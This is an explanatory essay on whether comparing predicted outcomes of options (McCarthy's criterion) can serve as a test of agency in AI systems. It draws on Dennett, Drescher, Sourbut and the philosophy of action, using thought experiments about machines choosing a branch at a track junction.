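# Deliberation over options as a test of agency in AI systems

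## What is meant by agent, goal and responsibility

In the most general philosophical sense, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about what that capacity requires and whether any AI system has it. One proposal, the deliberation test, counts a system as an agent when there is evidence that it represents at least two actions open to it, predicts the outcome of each, and selects one by comparing those outcomes. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a criterion of this kind.

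Passing the deliberation test might support the claim that a system has goals, or the claim that it is responsible for what it does, so that it would be fitting to blame it, praise it or demand that it account for its actions. These claims need separate arguments, because a hungry rat plausibly has a goal without being responsible for anything.

### Three machines at a junction

Suppose a track forks left and right, with a token worth 5 points at the end of one branch and a token worth 1 point at the end of the other. The branches twist and cross, so the fork alone doesn't show which branch leads to which token. On each trial, a machine receives one of twenty maps, which shows both branches and both tokens, and then takes a branch.

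The lookup machine holds a table with one row for each map. The row for map 7 reads "left", so the machine turns left on that map. The cached-value machine holds two numbers for each map, one per branch, built up from the points it collected on earlier trips, and it takes the branch with the larger number. The tracing machine follows each branch across the map to its token, compares what the two tokens are worth and takes the better branch, with no stored answers or scores. The three machines turn the same way on all twenty maps.

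Only the tracing machine deliberates in the sense of the test. It has two options, meaning actions that it represents as ones it could take now, and it chooses its turn by comparing them. The lookup machine merely reacts to the map by outputting "left", without representing any alternative. The cached-value machine is harder to classify. It compares a number for left with a number for right, but neither number contains a prediction of what lies at the end of the branch, so on a strict reading it fails the test.

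In machine learning, a policy is the rule, stored or computed, that determines what a system does based on what it observes. At the junction, all three machines have the same policy but arrive at it in different ways.

A cached value is a stored score for an action, which the system learned from past results and uses without predicting the consequences afresh. A simple way to learn one is to move the old score part of the way towards the latest result:

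new score = old score + α × (points received − old score)

Here α is a fraction that sets the speed of learning. If α is one half, three trips down the left branch of map 7, each worth 5 points, raise that branch's score from 0 to 2.5, then 3.75, then 4.375. One trip down the right branch, worth 1 point, raises its score from 0 to 0.5.

Look-ahead means computing, at the time of choice, the later states that an action would lead to. This requires a model of the surroundings. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* divides that model into knowledge of where each action leads (turning left here brings you to Cedar Street) and knowledge of how good it is to be there. Knowledge of where an action leads can be probabilistic, such as a 40 per cent chance that an action in one state leads to another state.

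Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe look-ahead as a search through a tree of possible futures. The search grows quickly with depth. Ten successive forks with two branches each give 1,024 endpoints. Caching avoids the search by using memory instead of computation, but the stored score is no longer linked to the outcome that produced it. Suppose someone announces that the 5-point token is now worth nothing. The tracing machine, given the new value, turns right on map 7 at the next trial. The cached-value machine, with the scores above, makes four more fruitless trips to the left before its score there drops below 0.5. The lookup machine keeps turning left until someone rewrites its table.

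"Goal-directed" usually has a narrower meaning in psychology than in work on AI. Psychologists, as Dolan and Dayan explain, call behaviour goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller* gives the example of a thirsty rat in a T-shaped maze with water at the left end. The rat may go left because it predicts water and wants it, or because going left has been rewarded so often that it would do so even with the water gone. Psychologists count only the first as goal-directed and call the second a habit. In work on AI, goal-directedness usually means the degree to which behaviour serves to bring about some outcome, so a habit can be highly goal-directed in this sense. Under the psychologists' definition, the cached-value machine has no goal simply because of how the word is defined,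 but that conclusion ought to require an argument.

### What philosophers mean by agency

Engineers use "agent" broadly. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, quotes Russell and Norvig's classic AI textbook, which treats AI as the study of agents and counts anything as an agent if it takes in information about its surroundings and acts. All three junction machines do that. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics in software engineering, warns that the word means something rather different in philosophy. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that questions of responsibility and rights do not arise for agents in the engineers' sense.

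The philosophical starting point is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* calls the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. It explains action in terms of intentional action, and closely ties acting intentionally to acting for a reason. If you turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". The reason for an action typically has two parts, a goal and a view of how to reach it.

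The standard theory adds that an event is an intentional action if the right mental states (beliefs, desires, intentions) cause it in the right way. The words "in the right way" are there to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and forms the intention to loosen his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hand slips. The right mental state caused the right movement, but he did not act. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and it remains the most persistent problem for the theory.

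The tracing machine comes fairly close to the standard pattern. It has something like a goal (the more valuable token) and something like a view of how to reach it (on this map, go left), and together these produce the turn. The lookup machine has nothing like a view of how to reach a goal, since its row for map 7 contains "left" but no reason for it.

Still, the standard theory and the deliberation test set different conditions. A woman who wants milk, believes there is milk in the fridge and walks over to it acts intentionally, even if she never considered doing anything else. Under the test's definitions, her walk is a reaction. Conversely, a route planner might represent options and outcomes, which is all the test requires, without having the beliefs and desires that the standard theory requires.

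Some rivals of the standard theory would make the deliberation test largely irrelevant. Agent-causal views hold that the agent itself, as a lasting substance, causes the action, and that no sequence of mental events can take its place. Volitionists trace action to uncaused acts of will. On both views, comparing predicted outcomes is only a chain of events, and agency must come from something else. Most philosophers of action reject both views. Critics object that causation by a substance doesn't explain why an action happens when it does, and that uncaused acts of will are hard to reconcile with a brain in which every event has some cause.

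A different challenge starts from simple organisms. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), whose account the encyclopedia summarises, define a minimal agent as a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. They take this activity to be regulating its exchanges with the environment to keep itself alive. Bacteria are agents on this account, but no artificial system is, because none maintains itself through a metabolism. The deliberation test gives the opposite results, counting the tracing machine as an agent and excluding the bacterium.

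Other critics cite skilled people, such as practised drivers and jazz improvisers, who respond to the situation without planning. These critics see no need to posit inner representations at all. Defenders of the standard theory reply that it never required conscious deliberation, and that such skills usually serve a longer-term intention, like getting home. They also ask how anyone could plan for next year without representing it. This seems a good defence of the role of beliefs and desires in agency, but a weaker defence of the role of deliberation, since a driver's small steering corrections look like agency and involve no comparison of options.

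*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) draws no single line between agents and non-agents, but lists seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees, starting from a minimum like that of a motion-sensitive light switch. Several are closely related to the deliberation test: representing the available behaviours, assigning expected values to them, and selecting on that basis. On this scheme the cached-value machine is no longer an awkward case, because it has values for its available behaviours and selects by them but lacks the capacity to plan. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer from the deliberation test will have to explain why the line belongs where the test draws it.

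### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, one of which attributes goals to it without requiring knowledge of its insides. From the physical stance, you make the prediction from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, the strategy that attributes goals, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, you might predict that a chess computer will not take your knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook.

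Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. One objection is that everything would then have beliefs and desires. For example, we could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that the stance gives no predictive advantage here, since we already knew what the lectern would do.

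Dennett credits Robert Nozick with another worry, that goals become relative to the observer. Martians who could compute the behavior of every particle on Wall Street would not need to mention brokers or their wishes. Dennett answers that they would be missing something real. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors through countless different physical movements, all with the same effect on the market, and only someone who recognizes them as orders can see what they have in common. Observers are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

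Under the intentional stance, all three machines at the junction qualify as intentional systems, because you can predict every turn by assuming that each wants the 5-point token and can read a map. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) states explicitly that a system predictable in this way qualifies "whatever its innards". Alignment researchers have since built formal measures of goal-directedness on this idea.

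Two qualifications bring Dennett's view nearer to the deliberation test. First, he grants very little to simple devices. A thermostat's "belief" is about a boiler only because somebody wired it to one, and the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank. The junction machines qualify for little more. Second, he holds that in versatile systems the demand for successful prediction severely limits what the internal mechanism can be. A table of twenty rows can match the tracing machine on twenty maps, but to match it on every map anyone might draw, the table would need a row for each map, and at some point tracing becomes the only practical way to do as well.

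Wong classes approaches like Dennett's as behavioural and contrasts them with architectural ones, which require an agent to have a certain inner organisation. Behavioural approaches tend to find agents everywhere, since people readily see purposes even in geometric shapes moving about a screen. Architectural approaches risk chauvinism, because they start from creatures we already accept as agents and may exclude others merely for being built differently. Wong concludes that a judgement about an AI system has to draw on both. The deliberation test is architectural because it requires a certain kind of process, though behaviour can supply some of the evidence for that process.

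### Looking inside a network

We can tell the junction machines apart by reading their programs. Most current AI systems, however, are neural networks, whose programmers did not write the decision procedure and cannot just read it in the code. For each input, a network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, one layer at a time until the last layer produces an output. Researchers who want to know whether a network compares options have to look for the comparison in those numbers.

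One tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information out of a network's activations. If each junction machine were a network, a probe might recover from the activations on map 7 which token lies at the end of the right branch, the branch not taken. This alone would be weak evidence that the machine uses the information, because all three machines receive the map as input, so the information could be present even in the lookup machine without affecting its turn. To test whether a machine uses the information, researchers can intervene by changing the activations, for instance so that they encode the 5-point token at the end of the right branch, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If the machine now turns right, that is evidence that it was using the information.

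A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, produces text one token at a time. A token here is a word or part of a word, unrelated to the tokens on the track. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token of existing text. Wong describes how ChatGPT's developers then tuned it for conversation, using example answers and human ratings of its replies. When such a system sends an email or runs a program, surrounding software finds a command in the model's output and carries it out.

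Strictly speaking, a language model's policy maps the text so far to the next token. Deliberation could therefore happen in the network's activations, where it might compare options while computing a single token without any reader seeing the comparison, or in the text before its answer, where it might write the options out and weigh them.

### Having goals and being responsible

Suppose a worker is standing on the left branch of map 7, and each machine turns left and injures him. Each machine is causally responsible for the injury, but whether it is morally responsible is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If that person had no reason to expect the explosion, they caused it but may well not be to blame. To judge someone morally responsible is to credit them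 with certain powers and to see the act as arising, in the right way, from their use of those powers. Normal adults may have these powers. Most people think very young children and other animals lack them, though few would deny that a toddler reaching for a biscuit has a goal.

Philosophers dispute what the powers are. One candidate is a kind of control that leaves the agent able to do otherwise. A system can represent an option without being able to take it, so the deliberation test can mislead here by making it seem that the system had another choice. Given map 7 and the same values for the tokens, the tracing machine turns left every time, just as the lookup machine does.

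The tracing machine might be able to forecast the injury, which the lookup machine cannot do. If its map marks the worker, it could predict that turning left would injure him and still turn left, because nothing in its ranking of outcomes counts against hurting people. That would be grounds for blaming a person, but in the machine it might only show that its builders left harm to people out of the ranking, in which case the blame seems to be theirs.

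The law can assign duties and liabilities to something without settling whether it is a moral agent, as it already does for companies. For this reason, Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency. A court or legislature could treat an AI system as a legal agent without assuming that it is a moral one.

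## McCarthy's criterion of comparing consequences

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) addresses how anyone could have free will if every event follows from earlier ones by fixed laws. He examines how a deterministic mechanism makes decisions and divides it into two parts. The first computes the possible actions and their consequences. The second determines which action has the most preferable consequences and carries it out. McCarthy says such a system has simple deterministic free will, and suggests the term "imitation free will" for anyone whose philosophy rules out calling it real free will. A system that responds directly to its situation, without comparing consequences, has neither kind of free will.

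McCarthy had held a version of this view for decades. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted an intelligent program to decide as people often do, by evaluating the results of the different actions it can take. The program also had to show that it could take any of those actions, in an exact sense of "can", while accepting that its own workings are deterministic.

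McCarthy keeps the theory simple by leaving a lot out. A system can have this kind of free will without knowing it or being able to talk about it. He thinks praise and blame require more structure than the theory includes, and he sets aside games in which the best strategy is to randomise. He recommends that philosophers also start with simple cases, since in his opinion they often insist on treating a phenomenon in full generality first.

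### Two formulas and a greedy man

McCarthy writes the theory in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. A situation, s, is a state of the world at an instant, and Result(e, s) is the situation that follows if event e occurs in s. Many different events might occur in s, so a theory made up only of Result statements branches. It gives a next situation for each possible event and leaves open which event takes place. To close the question, you add axioms of the form Occurs(e, s), meaning that e does occur in s. These fix the next situation:

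Occurs(e, s) → Next(s) = Result(e, s)

McCarthy's *Actions and Other Events in Situation Calculus* gives the example of a room with two vents that becomes stuffy when both are blocked. The theory does not at first determine whether a man called Pat will then unblock a vent. Adding an axiom that Pat unblocks a vent whenever the room is stuffy allows the theory to predict what he will do.

The formulas for free will also settle what happens next, but by a different route. In slightly tidied notation, they are:

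Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

The actor is a person, animal or machine, and a1 and a2 are two actions it might perform in situation s. Does(actor, a1) is the event of the actor performing a1. Prefers(actor, s1, s2) means that the actor prefers situation s1 to situation s2. According to the first formula, the actor does whichever action Choose picks out. According to the second, Choose picks a1 if the actor prefers the situation that a1 would lead to, and otherwise picks a2. (In a tie the actor takes a2, merely because of how the formula is written.)

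Pat's axiom links "stuffy" directly to "unblock" and includes no results. The second formula for free will contains Result twice, once for an action that the actor won't perform.

McCarthy illustrates the formulas with a man he calls greedy John, who is in situation S0 and has two actions available, A1 and A2:

Result(A1, S0) = S1

Result(A2, S0) = S2

Wealth(John, S1) = $2 million

Wealth(John, S2) = $1 million

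For all situations s and s′: if Wealth(John, s) > Wealth(John, s′), then Prefers(John, s, s′)

Two million is more than one million, so by the last line John prefers S1 to S2. S1 is the result of A1 and S2 is the result of A2, so the condition in the second formula holds and Choose(John, A1, A2, S0) = A1. The first formula then yields Occurs(Does(John, A1), S0), so John does A1 and ends up in S1 with $2 million.

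McCarthy omits, for brevity, the axioms that make A1 and A2 the only actions available. A full derivation would need them, because a third action worth $3 million would change the answer. He adds that longer lists of actions, or results that are only probable, would not alter the nature of the theory.

### A branching theory in a deterministic machine

Even after we have proved that John does A1, the statement Result(A2, S0) = S2 is still true, because it describes where A2 would lead even if nobody ever did it. John works out his options using a theory that branches, but the process that uses the theory is deterministic. Likewise, a chess program can go through thirty legal moves even though its code and the position determine which one it will choose.

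The program has a good reason to use such a theory. As McCarthy and Hayes observe, a program that decides by reasoning has not computed in advance what it will do. Until it finishes, it can appropriately treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. If it could look up its future decision, it would not need to compare options.

Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, give a similar account based on the fact that computation takes time. While their imagined machine is evaluating its options, it knows that it has at least two and doesn't yet know which it will take. They define their terms more strictly than McCarthy does. Free will is the ability to violate physics, which nothing has, and the exercise of free will is choosing between two or more options, which a machine can do. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of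 AI and the AI of Philosophy*, places the sensation of free will at the end of the first stage, when the system has calculated its choices but has not yet decided on one.

McCarthy stresses that Result(a1, s), as a real system computes it for comparison, is an approximation in some theoretical space, not a full state of the world. For greedy John, the approximation is a single number, his wealth. McCarthy counts inventing suitable approximations among the problems of building human-level AI.

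### Chess programs, lookup tables and reflexes

In an earlier paper on free will in robots, McCarthy (2000) describes a typical chess program, which lists the available moves, tries each to get a score, and plays the one with the highest score. He ascribes "a little free will" to the program because it considers alternatives, and none to a car. People also compare the consequences of different moves in detail, whereas the program compares only scores. They think about the set of moves as a whole too, for instance when they try to leave an opponent with few good ones.

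The usual program for tic-tac-toe also considers its choices. But the board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 19,683 positions. McCarthy points out that a program could therefore look up each position in a table and play the move listed there. The two programs would play identically, but only the first would have free will in his sense. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, had already built programs of the second kind for chess endings with five or fewer pieces.

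McCarthy concludes that the criterion depends on a system's structure and not just on its behaviour. An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell the two tic-tac-toe programs apart, however long the match. The timing of the comparison also matters. Thompson filled his tables by working backwards from finished games, which did involve comparing consequences, but he finished this before the game began, and the program that plays takes no part in it.

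As with the junction maps, behaviour becomes evidence of structure once a lookup table would be too big to build. A table for the full game of chess was infeasible, and all the chess programs of McCarthy's day looked ahead. He conjectured that any successful chess program must have at least simple deterministic free will. The conjecture is an empirical claim about what is feasible, and a program that chose good moves without using a table or search would refute it.

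His treatment of animals is less secure. He thinks that almost no animal behaviour involves comparing consequences, though he proposed an experiment with apes that might show otherwise. He supposes that a frog that sees two flies and catches one is reacting directly to what it sees, but he calls this view a prejudice. He would give it up if a physiologist found that a brain area that responds to the taste of a fly also responds when the frog only sees one, and that a frog with two flies in view imagines the taste of each in turn before choosing consistently between them. This evidence is mostly about the frog's brain, which fits his structural criterion.

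The blink reflex involves no free will by McCarthy's criterion, because the animal doesn't compare options when it blinks. Weighing whether to push through some bushes at the risk of a scratched eye would involve free will. If a species with eyes but no blink reflex evolves one, its members can avoid many corneal injuries. Dennett, who was writing about the evolution of freedom at the time, would call these injuries "evitable", meaning avoidable. He and McCarthy differ little on this case, since Dennett wrote to McCarthy that the reflex involves no significant free will in Dennett's sense either.

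Under McCarthy's criterion, practice can make an action stop counting as an exercise of free will. Comparing consequences is too slow for many situations, and McCarthy notes that training often serves to replace it with an automatic response. When a tennis player who used to think about where to place a return learns to hit it automatically, the stroke no longer meets the criterion, even though the player has improved. This seems right as a description of the stroke, but it makes the criterion an awkward measure of how much of an agent the player is.

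McCarthy also considers a looser version of the second formula, in which preferences apply directly to actions:

Choose-action(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers-action(actor, a1, a2, s) then a1 else a2

The cached-value machine at the junction satisfies this looser version, though it fails the original one. McCarthy is doubtful about the looser version because he doesn't see how to represent commonsense preferences between actions except as preferences between their results. But cached values seem to represent preferences between actions without representing them as preferences between results, at least in a machine, so his doubt is a weak reason to exclude systems that rely on them.

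### Drescher's choice machines

The AI researcher Gary Drescher made nearly the same distinction, between situation-action machines and choice machines, and McCarthy says Drescher's "choice system" corresponds pretty well to his own idea. Dennett explains the distinction in Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview about his book *Freedom Evolves*. A situation-action machine follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A". Dennett compares it to a person who keeps a list in a wallet, looks up each important decision and does what is written there without knowing why. A choice machine predicts the outcomes of several actions and picks one according to how much it values those outcomes. Dennett thinks the choice machine is much more free.

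*Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (Drescher, 2009) describes a creature in a simulated world whose program fixes everything that will happen. The creature has fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it went right and fall if it went left, so it goes right. It was never going to go left, partly because it reasoned about what would happen if it did. Drescher argues that this is a real choice. To people who object that the outcome was already determined, he replies that they might as well deny that a computer really adds up a list of numbers because the total was already determined.

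Drescher differs from McCarthy on what counts as a consequence. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, you may take a closed box alone or with a clear box containing $1,000. The closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. A benefactor has already simulated you very accurately, and put the million in only if the simulated you took the closed box alone. On a causal reading of Result, your action cannot change what is in the closed box, so taking both always leaves you $1,000 better off, and McCarthy's formulas lead you to take both. Drescher instead considers what would be true if you took only the closed box. He concludes that the million would be there, even though your choice wouldn't cause it to be there, so he would take only the closed box.

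For the deliberation test, it doesn't matter who is right. Either reasoner represents two options and chooses between them by comparing outcomes, as would a reasoner with a plainly mistaken theory of consequences.

### Whether free will needs complexity

According to McCarthy, Dennett argued in two books that a system must be complex to have free will. McCarthy disagrees and thinks it would be interesting to design the simplest possible system that has it. A tic-tac-toe program that considers its choices is already simpler than a chess program. He suggests that Greedy John may be about as simple as a system with free will can get.

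McCarthy had made the same case in 2000 against the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who thought complexity central to our ordinary notion of a free action. His counterexample formalises the sentence "I can, but I won't", which he credits to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. The main formula is:

Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ Result(a′, s) <good Result(a, s) → ¬WillDo(a′, s)

If the system can bring about the result of a, and the result of a′ is worse, then it will not do a′. Because a′ is still possible, a small program can represent an action as something it can do but won't do.

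Much of McCarthy's disagreement with Dennett is about what to call free will. In the Reason interview, Dennett is interested in the freedom that makes people accountable. He thinks a responsible brain differs from a nonresponsible one in its organisation, particularly in its capacity to respond to information and reasons and to reflect on what it is doing, which plausibly requires a complex system. McCarthy's criterion doesn't require reflection, and he sets accountability aside.

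Greedy John's choice depends on the predicted consequences, even though his predictions are just two stored lines, one for each action, which makes him look rather like a lookup table with an extra column. If his wealth in S2 were raised to $3 million and nothing else changed, the same formulas would have him do A2, while a table with the single row "in S0, do A1" would still produce A1. So the distinction holds even in the smallest case, and McCarthy seems to be right that it doesn't depend on complexity. But anyone who adopts his criterion as a test of agency must then accept that a program of a few lines can pass.

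### What "could have done otherwise" means

Suppose John has done A1, and someone says that he could have done A2. Given his preferences and the laws of his world, he was always going to do A1. McCarthy's theory helps little with free will unless it provides a sense in which the statement is true.

McCarthy and Hayes define what a machine can do by treating the world as a network of simple machines that send one another signals. To test one machine, they disconnect its output wires and feed in other signals. The machine can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those wires would bring it about, regardless of what the machine would actually have sent. In their example, three machines all start in state 0, and at each step machine 2 adds to its own state the signal from machine 1 plus twice the signal from machine 3. Machine 1 first sends a 2, so machine 2 jumps to state 2,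 and it can never go down again. If machine 1 had sent a 1, machine 2 would have gone to state 1. So machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1, but won't. Machine 3 can't, because whatever it sends, the 2 from machine 1 carries machine 2 past state 1.

This makes "can" true of one machine and false of another, even in a fully deterministic system, in a way that anyone can check, so it is more than a change of name. It also fits some ordinary complaints about freedom. As McCarthy remarks, East Germany denied its citizens choices, but not the kind of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics.

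The definition has two drawbacks. First, what a person can do depends on where you cut. McCarthy and Hayes note that if you cut at a man's joints, he can run at top speed for an hour, since some sequence of joint movements would do it. If you cut at the nerves that feed his muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle, whether or not he ever learned. If you cut at whatever part of him makes decisions, he can't dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy and Hayes accept this dependence and advise against looking for a single best notion of "can". Second, this "can" depends on a machine's place in the network and not on what is inside it. If the lookup machine's wheels are fed the signal for "right" at the junction, it turns right, so it could have turned right just as much as the tracing machine could. But only the tracing machine represents the right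 turn and uses its predicted result in choosing to go left.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from that inner representation. In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), he proposes that the feeling of being able to do something comes from a label in the brain's planning algorithm. The algorithm marks basic actions as reachable, then does the same for whatever they would lead to. For example, you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, so you can break the window. In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky insists that this "could" differs from physical possibility, and that you can make a choice without having been physically able to choose differently.

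One commenter there replied that this achieves nothing. Someone ignorant of celestial mechanics might think Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning the mechanics, they might still maintain that it could be elsewhere if it wanted to, but this only means that Mars could be elsewhere if Mars were different. Another commenter recognised the position as classical compatibilism, the old view that you could have done otherwise if you would have done so had you chosen to.

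The Mars objection seems half right. Mars doesn't represent other positions in its orbit, whereas John does A1 because he compared it with A2. The criterion therefore explains why a deliberating system has to treat several actions as possible, and how doing so helps to produce the one it performs. It doesn't explain how John might have done A2 with exactly the same past and laws, so it offers only a substitute to people who mean that by "could have done otherwise".

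Even the half that it explains is incomplete, because the formulas assume that the values of Result are already known. McCarthy supplied them for greedy John, but a machine that reasons about its own program would have to work out what would happen if it did something that the program will never do. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a procedure that can get this wrong. The procedure starts from the best outcome and looks for a proof that some action implies it. Suppose it assesses an agent with three actions, High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent's program always outputs Low. In ordinary logic, an if-statement with a false first half is true, whatever the second half is. The agent provably never outputs Med, so "if it outputs Med, the outcome is 3" is provable, and a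 procedure that considers Med before High will recommend Med.

Soares and Fallenstein add that this failure doesn't arise when the agent being assessed is the procedure itself, though they doubt the approach is right in general. Cutting the output wires avoids the false proof, but they note that it may be hard to say where to cut if, for instance, an agent distributes itself across several machines. Drescher also concedes that a convincing case would need a theory of what "would be if" means, which his talk does not supply.

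The deliberation test requires only that a system represent A2 as something it could do, not that A2 was open in any deeper sense. The phrase "free will" is harder to defend, even by McCarthy's own standard. McCarthy holds that ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Saying that a chess program could have taken the rook conveys that it examined the capture and gave it a lower score. But if you say the same about your teammate, you may well be complaining that she should have taken it, and nothing in the two formulas would justify that complaint.

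## What counts as an option and as weighing it

McCarthy's formulas take the list of actions as given. In *Deliberation Everywhere*, the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut (2022) includes the step that produces the options, dividing deliberation into proposing, promoting and acting. A system generates candidates from its current state, promotes or demotes each one by some criterion, and acts on the result. In a restaurant, you might think of the soup and the fish, find that the fish appeals more, and order it.

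A reaction is the limiting case, in which there is only one candidate and it goes straight into action without promotion. On this scheme even a rock deliberates in a degenerate way, since it always "proposes" the one thing it does, so Sourbut reserves the term proper deliberation for systems with at least two candidates. Promotion can either select a single candidate or favor some candidates by degrees. A parliament's vote adopts one course and drops the other, whereas an ant colony lays more scent on the trails to better food, which gradually shifts worker traffic.

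### Thermostats, gradient descent and climbing plants

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets too cold. An observer can list two things it might do, but the thermostat only reacts, because it never considers what would happen if it left the heating off.

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. It calculates which small change to the network's internal numbers would reduce its errors fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Sourbut classifies each step as a reaction because the calculation produces only one candidate. There are two small exceptions. Some versions try several step sizes and keep the best, and after each step, something has to determine whether to take another or stop.

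Natural selection, by contrast, is Sourbut's basic example of proper deliberation. Mutation proposes variants, and the fitter ones spread. But mutation is an extremely crude source of proposals, and natural selection uses far more resources than gradient descent for comparable results. Gradient descent does well with a single candidate because that candidate is usually good. So a system that only reacts can be highly goal-directed, in the sense common in AI research, and comparing millions of candidates can be very inefficient.

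Climbing plants also count as deliberators on this account. Their shoots sweep about, test for support and light, and grow or coil where conditions are favourable. Sourbut thinks this is as much a search as natural selection is. It is much faster, partly because the plant searches only two or three dimensions, and partly because its shoots tend to grow upwards and rarely double back.

The deliberation test gives a different result for evolution and probably for the plant, because it requires a system to predict what an action leads to before taking it. Natural selection evaluates a variant by whether it lives or dies, and a plant gets information about a spot by growing there. If the tracing machine drove down both branches, looked at the tokens and came back for the better one, we would call that trial and error. Nothing in Sourbut's description suggests that the plant represents its further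 growth, though one could argue that a tendril touching a wall gathers evidence about what growing further there would bring, which is at least a start on prediction.

Sourbut's examples also show that anyone applying the test must specify which system they are testing. An ant colony can compare food sources even if no single ant does. If you ask an image generator for ten pictures and keep the best, the generator only reacts, but the system made up of you and the generator deliberates. The same is true of software that has a language model draft several plans and a second program rank them.

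### Comparing scores and comparing outcomes

A Q-learning system learns cached values, or scores, like those of the machine at the junction, and takes the action with the highest score when it isn't experimenting. For Sourbut, the available actions are the candidates and the scores promote them, so the system deliberates "in a very basic way". McCarthy's criterion requires a comparison of results, which a table of scores doesn't contain.

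Suppose the cached-value machine has made so many trips on map 7 that its scores have settled at 5 for left and 1 for right. Before the next trial, both it and the tracing machine receive notice of a change. The tracing machine can use the notice in its predictions, but the cached-value machine can change a score only by making a trip.

| Notice | Stored scores (left, right) | Cached-value machine | Predicted points (left, right) | Tracing machine |
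|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5, 1 | left | 5, 1 | left |
| Left token now worth 3 | 5, 1 | left | 3, 1 | left |
| Right token now worth 8 | 5, 1 | left | 5, 8 | right |
| Left branch now ends at a wall | 5, 1 | left | 0, 1 | right |

If nothing changes, the machines turn the same way and their numbers match. They turn different ways only when a change reverses the order of the outcomes, either because a token's worth has changed or because a branch now leads somewhere else. The wall is the less serious problem for the cached-value machine, since a few wasted trips will correct its score for left. If the right token is now worth 8, the machine will keep turning left for 5 points, and its score for right will not be corrected unless something makes it try that branch.

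On a workable reading of the test, a system predicts an outcome if it represents what an action leads to separately from how good that is, so that information about either can change its choice. A defender of stored scores could say that a score is also a prediction, of how many points an action will bring. Greedy John also predicted a single number, his wealth of $2 million, but he used his theory to identify first the situation that an action leads to and then, separately, how wealthy he would be in it. If he learns that he would also lose his friends in that situation, he can add the new fact and, if he cares about friends, choose differently. A bare score doesn't identify an outcome, so there is nothing to attach the new fact to.

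This still doesn't let anyone classify a neural network by its output alone. A network that computes two scores from the map, instead of storing them, might trace both branches or use a learned shortcut, and its last layer would output two numbers either way.

### The triviality objection

An image classifier scores each possible label, such as "cat" or "dog", and reports the one with the highest score. Sourbut accepts that this, too, could arguably be called deliberation. A language model likewise scores its possible next tokens. If scoring several outputs and picking one is enough, nearly every neural network in use deliberates, and the deliberation test excludes little beyond thermostats and reflexes.

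The loose reading also makes the verdict depend on engineering details that seem irrelevant to agency. Sourbut counts a controller that scores a fixed list of actions as deliberating, but one that draws a continuous quantity directly from a learned distribution as reacting. Suppose a robot arm's network outputs the angle to which the arm should turn. The arm counts as reacting, but if engineers replace the network with one that scores 36 fixed angles, it counts as deliberating, even if it moves in almost the same way. It is hard to believe that rounding an angle could turn something into an agent. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the scheme as a test of agency, though not for Sourbut, who offered it as an analysis of algorithms and deliberately avoided the word "agent".

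One reply is to require, as McCarthy does, that the system predict the consequences of its options. A classifier's score for "cat" measures how well the label fits the picture, not what would happen if the classifier gave that answer. A language model's probability for a token likewise estimates how well the token continues the text, and the model need not predict what would happen if it produced that token.

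*Optimisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour selected for its results. A hacker looking for a way into a secure system and a program that searches ahead in Connect Four are both guided by predictions. The post classes bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic as a case of selection, along with gradient descent on Atari games. A commenter objects that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and no competition between them, which agrees with Sourbut's view of it as a reaction. The deliberation test does not require settling this disagreement, because neither gradient descent nor natural selection predicts what its changes will lead to.

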